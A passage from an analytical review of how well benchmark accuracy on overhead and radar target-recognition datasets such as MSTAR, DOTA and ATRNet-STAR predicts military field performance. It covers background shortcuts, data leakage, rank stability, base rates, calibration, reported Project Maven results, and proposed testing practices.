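Studies of other overhead datasets suggest how large these effects could be. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found exact copies of training images in the test set of a dataset for outlining buildings. A published model had an average precision of 79.7% on the copied images and 65.4% on the others. The overall figure was 79.4%, which suggests that nearly all the test images were copies.

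*A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan, 2024) examines the effect of testing a model on sites it saw in training. The xBD dataset shows buildings before and after 22 disasters, and its usual test images come from disasters that are also in the training set. The researchers retrained a competition-winning model on fourteen disasters and tested it on five others. They kept nearby disasters in the same set, including two fires listed as different that turned out to be the same one. The score fell by roughly 20% for buildings with minor damage and roughly 50% for those with major damage, but by only a few points for undamaged and destroyed buildings. The new disasters also differed in house style and type of damage, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change of location.

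Adjacent tiles may do less harm than shared sites. *Fields of The World* (2024), a dataset for mapping farm fields, compared test tiles bordering training tiles with test tiles that did not. It found no significant difference in any country and concluded that proximity had not influenced the results. But the isolated test tiles were at the center of nine-tile blocks, so only one tile separated them from the training tiles. The comparison therefore cannot show how a model would perform in a region absent from its training data.

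Dataset designers have begun to pay more attention to geography when splitting data. *reBEN* (2024) replaced the original split of BigEarthNet, a large satellite dataset, because it had put overlapping images in different sets. *FLORO* (2026) reports an audit of a vegetation dataset in which none of the 296 validation and test tiles overlapped a training tile, but all of them touched the edge of one. The paper warns against treating such a split as a test on a separate region.

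### Removing or replacing the surroundings

Ford, Hutchison and colleagues (2023) removed the background from DOTA chips in *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery*, a study funded by NGA. They set everything outside hand-drawn outlines of the objects to black. The table shows accuracy for a small vision transformer, first with all fifteen classes and then with the eight most common, each with 10,000 training examples.

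| Training chips | Test chips | Fifteen classes | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | With background | 88.2% | 64.3% |
| Object only | With background | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| Object only | Object only | 88.8% | 70.4% |

The network did slightly or clearly better when the background was missing from both sets, so it didn't need the ground to reach its normal accuracy. Accuracy dropped in the middle row because the network had been trained without any background, not because it had lost a cue. Ford and colleagues think the network treated the ground as part of the object, since it labelled many more objects as storage tanks.

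The fifteen-class scores are less informative than they seem. About 74% of the objects listed for the dataset are small vehicles, so always answering "small vehicle" would score around 74% on a test set with the same mix. The study also covers very little background. The ordinary chips ended at the edge of the box around each object, so they included the concrete between a plane's wings but not the rest of the airport.

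Ford and colleagues conclude that training on objects alone does not improve generalisation. However, their ordinary test chips came from the same dataset as the training chips, so, as with MSTAR, a benefit might appear only in images of new terrain.

Moving objects to unusual places is a more direct test, but no one seems to have tried it on xView or DOTA. In the closest experiment, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) took 44 images in which a detector had found seals with enough confidence and placed the seals from each image in 15 new settings. The detector missed them in only 42 of the 660 resulting images (6.4%).

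The detector lost almost no seals in offices and cities, the strangest settings for them, but it lost 32% on beaches, 18% among rocks and 16% in winter scenes, where sand, stones or snow sometimes hid their features. Some settings also produced false alarms, such as clouds labelled as seals. This suggests that tests of vehicle detectors should separate the effects of visual clutter from those of unfamiliar places. The results may be too favourable because the study left out seals that were difficult to detect from the start.

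*ContextShift* (2026) uses a method that researchers could adapt to overhead images. It keeps the objects from ordinary photographs but replaces the background with a plain pattern or a natural scene that contains no detectable objects. Any false alarm then comes from the new background or the editing rather than from an unlabelled object.

### New places and new datasets

Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four car detectors on aerial photographs from Selwyn in New Zealand or on DOTA, then tested them on images from Utah. The team included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory. They also used an image generator to make synthetic Utah scenes with labelled cars. The generator was trained on real Utah images labelled only for whether they contained a car. The table gives average precision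 on the Utah test images.

| Detector | Trained on New Zealand | Synthetic Utah, starting from New Zealand | Trained on DOTA | Synthetic Utah, starting from DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1% | 69.3% | 52.5% | 75.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| ViTDet | 55.7% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 67.1% |

Synthetic Utah images improved every detector by 4 to 23 points, so the unfamiliar look of Utah probably caused at least part of the original errors. Resolution can't explain the gain, because all the images had pixels 12.5 cm wide. The change in appearance included the cars as well as the ground. Each image covered a square only 14 m across, which left little room for distant context. Fewer than 1% of the Utah test images contained a car, so false alarms on empty ground could lower the score considerably.

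Mundhenk and colleagues found a much smaller effect with photographs that also came from Selwyn and Utah. Their network scored 98.89% on Utah chips after training on five other places, compared with 99.14% after training on all six. The error rate rose by about 30%, but from under 1%. Training on five places instead of one may have made the network more tolerant of new locations, and the task was easier because the network only had to judge the centre of each chip.

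Other tasks show larger failures. *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019) reports "almost no generalization" when models trained to outline buildings were tested on unseen cities. *CrossEarth* (2024) trained models to label every pixel in images of Potsdam, then tested them on images of Vaihingen, another German town, in the same colour bands. Several models pretrained on overhead images often scored close to zero on cars.

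Tests across datasets need to control for difficulty. Xia and colleagues trained one detector on DOTA and another on UCAS-AOD, an older dataset of planes and cars with clearer backgrounds, then tested each detector on both datasets.

| Test set and object | Trained on UCAS-AOD | Trained on DOTA |
|---|---|---|
| UCAS-AOD, planes | 90.7% | 87.2% |
| UCAS-AOD, small vehicles | 88.2% | 65.1% |
| DOTA, planes | 62.9% | 74.8% |
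| DOTA, small vehicles | 44.2% | 46.2% |

The detector trained on UCAS-AOD scored 44 points lower for small vehicles on DOTA than on UCAS-AOD. A detector trained on DOTA did only 2 points better on that dataset, so most of the drop came from DOTA being harder. For planes, the gain from training on DOTA was 12 points. The experiment does not separate the effect of the background from differences in resolution, object size and labelling.

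### When the surroundings help

A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 90 pixels in xView. In an image from the Chinese satellite GF-2, with pixels 0.81 m wide, it covers about 12. A skip, a shed roof and a car can look the same at that size, and the best evidence that an object is a car may be its position between two white lines in a car park.

Many detectors for small objects take in more of the scene around each object. *R²-CNN* (2019), which searches large satellite images for tiny objects, attributes some false alarms to networks that take in too little of this surrounding area. *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) describes several newer ways to widen a detector's view, including larger filters and attention across the whole image. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) adds that context can help a system identify a partly hidden object and direct its search.

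Mundhenk and colleagues measured how much context helps in recognizing cars by training separate networks on image chips with different amounts of the surroundings blacked out. Accuracy rose until the visible square was 192 pixels, or 29 m, across and then fell slightly. They estimate that context matters in only 1% or 2% of cases, mainly cars that are hard to see. But their pixels were 15 cm wide, so each car was 24 to 48 pixels long. Context should help more in coarser satellite images, but there seems to be no similar experiment at 0.3 m or 0.8 m per pixel.

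Detectors also differ in how much they use context. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) completely hid the objects in ordinary photographs and found that YOLO, which processes the whole image at once, was the best at predicting them from their surroundings. A detector with this ability may do well on partly hidden vehicles but also report vehicles that aren't there.

### When vehicles leave roads and bases

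Context stops helping when objects move to places where they were rare in training. In a hypothetical example, an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 95% of them on roads and car parks, which cover 5% of the ground. A detector finds 90% of vehicles regardless of location and raises 2,000 false alarms, spread evenly across the area. An engineer then adds a filter that rejects every detection outside roads and car parks. When war later begins, 60% of the vehicles are hidden in fields and along tree lines.

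| | No filter | Filter, peacetime | Filter, wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 900 | 855 | 360 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 31% | 90% | 78% |

In peacetime the filter removes 95% of the false alarms but also discards 45 real vehicles. In wartime it misses nearly two-thirds of the vehicles, but 78% of its reports are correct, so an analyst who checks only those reports might not notice how many vehicles are missing.

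A neural network would normally treat the road as evidence of a vehicle, not as a requirement. Mundhenk and colleagues wanted their network to balance location against appearance in this way, so that it would still detect an obvious car in an unusual place. But a network can learn this balance only from its training examples, and if almost every vehicle in them is on a road, missing the others adds little to the training loss. The detector is most likely to miss off-road vehicles that are small, camouflaged or partly under trees, because their appearance gives it little evidence to outweigh the location.

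The danger of relying on background varies with the type of target. Ships will still be on water in a war, and large transport aircraft will still need runways, although they may use unfamiliar ones. Trucks and armoured vehicles can leave the roads, and helicopters can land in fields. Tests for these targets could report the detection rate on roads and bases separately from the rate elsewhere, with enough examples elsewhere to make that rate reliable.

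## What benchmark accuracy says about combat performance

A 99% score on MSTAR is strong evidence that a network can separate the classes in that collection. A military buyer might also cite the score as evidence that the network is better than its rivals, that it will work in new terrain, or that a commander can trust its classifications, but it supports those claims less strongly. Public reports from trials and wars describe large drops in accuracy when conditions changed, but they seldom give enough detail to show whether the background caused the drops.

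### How much 3,203 test chips can show

If a network labels 99% of MSTAR's 3,203 test chips correctly, and the chips count as independent, the standard error of its score is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 3,203) ≈ 0.0018

or about 0.2 percentage points. The score is therefore a precise estimate of how often the network would be right on more chips of the same fourteen vehicles on the same ground. Shaya likewise concludes that such a score shows only that a network separates the classes under the conditions of one collection.

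For T62s in general, the sample is much smaller, because MSTAR contains one T62. Suppose a tester picks n tanks at random and the network recognises all of them. If the network fails on a share q of all such tanks, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

| Tanks tested, all recognised | Highest plausible failure rate |
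|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Including hundreds of image chips of the same tank does not lower the 95% accuracy, so that figure doesn't measure how well the classifier recognizes other tanks of the same type. Engineers have good reason to expect one T62 to look much like another, but they base this on their knowledge of how factories build tanks.

The same table applies to test sites, where there is less reason to expect uniformity. A network that passed at three randomly chosen sites could still fail at more than half of the others.

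### Whether the best network stays the best

A developer who doubts that a 99% score will carry over to the field may still use the benchmark to choose between networks. This works if the networks rank in roughly the same order of accuracy when conditions change.

MSTAR accuracy gives little basis for choosing between networks, since two that score 99.0% and 99.3% differ by about ten correctly classified chips. On SOC-40, the random split of ATRNet-STAR, the ten networks that Liu and colleagues compared range from 76.4% to 96.4%. The same ten also have scores under five changes of condition, so one can calculate how well their ranking holds.

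Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If dᵢ is the difference between network i's ranks on two tests, and n is the number of networks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For SOC-40 and the test on new scenes, the squared rank differences add up to 148, so ρ = 1 − 888/990 = 0.10. The table also compares SARATR-X, the best network on SOC-40, with the best network on each changed condition.

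| What changes | Rank correlation with SOC-40 | SARATR-X | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0.92 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Depression angle | 0.92 | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Polarisation | 0.85 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Scene | 0.10 | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Azimuth | −0.24 | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Choosing a network by its SOC-40 score would work well if only the band or polarisation changed, but it would lose 14 points in new scenes.

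With only ten networks, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. So the correlations for band, depression angle and polarisation are unlikely to be due to chance, while those for scene and azimuth can't be distinguished from zero. A single network can also change a correlation considerably. Without ViT, which came last on SOC-40 and first on new azimuths, the azimuth correlation rises from −0.24 to 0.05.

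The low correlation for new scenes comes mostly from three networks. Leaving out the two that use complex-valued images raises it to 0.40, and leaving out HDANet as well raises it to 0.61. Liu and colleagues credit these three with separating vehicles from clutter better than the others. The ranking of the other networks on the random split may therefore partly hold in new scenes, but accuracy on that split does not reflect how well a network separates vehicles from clutter, which is the ability that matters most in new scenes.

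Liu and colleagues' six object detectors show a stronger reversal. The rank correlation between the detectors' performance on SOC-40 and on new scenes is −0.49, and the two best detectors on SOC-40, SARATR-X and YOLOv10, are the two worst on new scenes.

The networks' ranking may hold when the band, polarisation or depression angle changes because those tests keep the vehicles in the same scenes. A network that is good at using the ground could then lead both before and after the change. But this does not explain why the ranking fails to hold in the azimuth test, which also keeps the scenes. A simpler possibility is that some networks learn better features of the vehicles, which still work after some changes but not others.

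Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the worse of their two text classifiers scored higher on the ordinary test. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on photographs, however, more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

### When most vehicles are not targets

Every chip in the standard MSTAR test shows a target, but most vehicles in the field are not targets. Suppose an area contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets, and a system raises an alarm for 99% of the targets and mistakenly for 5% of the other vehicles.

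| | Vehicles | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 99 |
| Other vehicles | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,094 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false acceptance rate, the share of correct alarms is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

On a test set with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles, 95% of the same system's alarms would be correct. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly help in the field. For half the alarms there to be correct, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

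A second look can help a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. If both looks had the same error rates, requiring an alarm from each would raise the share of correct alarms from 2% to 28%. But if the system mistook a truck for a tank because of the ground under it, a second image of the truck in the same place would probably produce the same mistake. A different kind of sensor, or an image taken after the truck has moved, would be a better check.

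A tester needs a large sample to show that false acceptances are as rare as 0.1%. If a system falsely accepted none of about 3,000 independent confusers, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. The common MSTAR confuser test uses two vehicles, which supply 548 chips at a depression angle of 15 degrees. Even a perfect score on those chips would be weak evidence of how a system would handle the thousands of kinds of truck, tractor and bus it might encounter.

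### An Air Force system that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that performed well until its input changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident in its answers.

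The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. The ground may have changed too, but Simpson did not mention it. The article calls the change "a subtle tweak", which seems wrong for a move from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one. In Shaya's angle experiments, networks trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees scored 22.4% at 60 degrees with the same sensor and scenes.

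Later retellings make the test sound closer to combat than it was. Katie Livingstone writes in a 2026 Air Force Times article that the program scored about 25% "in real conditions", but the original account describes only a test on data from a second sensor.

The gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence is a failure of calibration. A system is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration matters because an operator who sees low confidence can check the image or wait for another one, but has no such warning when the system is confidently wrong. Simpson found the program's overconfidence, which he blamed on the training data, more worrying than its low accuracy.

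Good calibration on a benchmark may not hold in the field either. In the example of rare targets, a developer could truthfully attach 95% confidence to each alarm on the balanced test set. Where one vehicle in 1,000 is a target, alarms with the same label would be right 2% of the time, even if the system detected targets and rejected other vehicles as well as before. Testers therefore need to check calibration on new ground and adjust it for how common targets are there.

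### Accuracy reported for Project Maven

The most detailed public figures from field use concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using neural networks to find objects in drone video and later added satellite images and other data. Most of the figures seem to be for photographs and video, not radar images, and the system has to find objects in whole scenes.

The earliest figures could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, says that more than half of the system's early detections were wrong. If the software found 80 of the 100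 objects in a scene but also raised 120 false alarms, 60% of its detections would be wrong.

Neither figure measures whether detections stay steady from one frame to the next, which also affected analysts' experience. Manson told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the first algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so the marks on the screen flickered. At 30 frames per second, software that detected an object in 80% of frames would miss it six times a second. Manson added that the algorithms also marked everything, and that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. Yet the same software later found a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, so a tool with many false alarms could still help someone able to check them.

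*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes the reported case closest to a change of background. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have learned what people look like against dust, but jungle also hides people and casts shadows on them, and their clothing may have differed. Running a Philippines-trained model on the same images would help separate these explanations. A score of 70% would mean that most of the drop came from unfamiliarity, while 30% would mean that the jungle images were harder.

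The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software and 30% for Maven in snow. Air Force Times gives almost the same figures, but for objects in general rather than tanks, and for bad weather or poor visibility rather than snow. Neither account gives the soldiers' accuracy in snow, so it is unclear whether snow affected the software more than it affected people. The changed background may not fully explain Maven's lower accuracy in snow, because snow can also cover the tank or blur the image.

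These numbers date from 2024 or earlier, and the models have changed since. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the models available when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find vehicles, which suggests that unfamiliar conditions had caused part of the problem. Manson gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

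Training on that column could also have created a new shortcut. If most of the tanks in the training images stood in a line on a road, a network could learn to rely on roads and lines of vehicles, and then miss a single tank under trees. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

*Point, click, destroy* gives a more useful kind of figure for Ukraine, where, long after its deployment, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area also contained 50 real targets and the software found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be correct. The review also reports that the algorithms struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which is a change in the vehicle rather than the background.

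Camouflage is another cause. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a published test result, and "capture" might mean finding a target or staying locked on to it. Matviyuk considers the technology effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

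Manson says that automatic target recognition run on board the American drones the book covers "has not been successful", although the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes the lack of success mainly to organisational problems: late delivery, infighting, and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone.

### Speed and strikes are not measures of accuracy

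Much of the public evidence for Maven's success concerns speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024 the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. In these exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This large gain in productivity does not show how often the software labelled objects correctly.

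Strike results are not a good measure of recognition accuracy either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three people inside died. A survivor said that all three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim. If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

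A strike can also go wrong without any recognition error. After a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, former military officials blamed outdated data that people had supplied to Maven, according to Air Force Times. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, according to Shabibi. Without that number, outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without the software. Even that comparison would not isolate recognition accuracy, because intelligence, weapons and human decisions also affect the outcome of a strike.

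### What a tester would need besides the score

Testers should put new sites first, because MSTAR provides the least evidence about performance there and accuracy drops so much on new ground. The sites need to vary in soil, vegetation and buildings, and testers should report the results for each one separately. A commander would want the separate results because an average of 80% could come from ten sites at 80%, or from eight at 100% and two at 0%.

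Each site also needs vehicles that were not in the training data. Several T72s with different equipment would cover some of the modifications crews make in wartime, and imaging them in more than one season would show the effect of snow and leaves.

Shaya recommends that researchers report background-only and target-only accuracy beside every benchmark score, along with the size of the mask. If the vehicles are off centre, they should also test how much the mask's position reveals. For tests at new angles, they should state the gap to the nearest training angle and whether they held the amount of training data fixed. The masking controls take two extra training runs per setting, so they would be easy to add to any paper, but they are one researcher's proposal and not an official standard.

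A military tester who receives a finished system may be unable to retrain it on masked images. The tester can instead take an image of a vehicle in a field, have the crew drive it away, and take another image of the empty field. If the system still reports the vehicle, it is responding to the ground, or perhaps to the tracks the vehicle left.

Swapping the vehicles gives an even clearer result. Suppose the developer trains a system on a T72 in one parking place and a T62 in another, and the tester then swaps the tanks. The system's accuracy will stay the same if it relies only on the vehicles, but it will get every answer wrong if it relies only on the ground. The test needs two tanks, two parking places and a second flight, so it costs far less than a new collection like ATRNet-STAR.

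Confusers should include objects common in the area, such as farm machinery and civilian trucks, parked on the same ground as the targets. The tester should report both the number of false alarms per square kilometre and the share of confusers the system rejects. A commander can use the false alarm rate to estimate how many images analysts will have to check each day.

The test should also include those analysts. CSIS notes that people remain responsible for validating Maven's labels, and their review could remove many false alarms. But Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst who works this way adds little independent evidence that a label is correct. A tester could measure the value of the review by inserting known false detections among the real ones and counting how many the analysts accept at their normal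 working speed.

Some of this evidence may already exist in reports that aren't public. The report of the NATO evaluation by Kempf and colleagues, for example, is restricted. Armed forces may therefore know much more about their systems than has been published. But outside researchers can't check whether those tests varied the terrain, and a buyer with access to the reports would need to ask.

### What MSTAR is still good for

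MSTAR can still be useful for development despite its weaknesses as a predictor of combat performance. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, accepts that high scores show that modern networks are effective, but argues that centred targets, fixed chip sizes, limited clutter and single-object scenes make the task artificially easy. In Milligan's preliminary experiments on ATRNet-STAR, even modest shifts and rotations of the target reduced accuracy substantially.

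Liu and colleagues, who want to replace MSTAR, say researchers still prefer it for several reasons besides the many earlier scores available for comparison. It includes the phase of the echoes, which many other datasets leave out, as well as their strength. Its classes are fairly balanced, it records the imaging angles, and information about its vehicles is easy to find online.

Studying how a turret's echo changes as the radar moves around it requires closely spaced views, which MSTAR has and most of ATRNet-STAR lacks. A single tank on a plain field can be an advantage for this, because fewer other things change.

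MSTAR's flaws have made it useful for studying shortcuts. Its vehicles have published outlines, and researchers have used several networks and methods to measure how much its background reveals. New methods for detecting background reliance can therefore be tested on MSTAR, and one that finds no usable information in the ground is probably flawed.

MSTAR can also be used to compare methods on a task harder than the standard one, such as training with 25 chips per class instead of about 300, because scores then have room to differ. The background may still help classifiers, so researchers would need the same controls as in the full test.

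Developers most commonly use MSTAR accuracy as a first check on a new program. MSTAR is small enough for quick experiments, and a network that scores 60% on it probably has a fault in its code or training. Setting the pass mark too high can eliminate better networks. A developer who discarded everything below 97% would keep the ordinary A-ConvNet and reject Li and colleagues' version with background masks, which was much more accurate on a new field. A pass mark of 90% would still catch most broken programs and would let both versions be tested on new ground.
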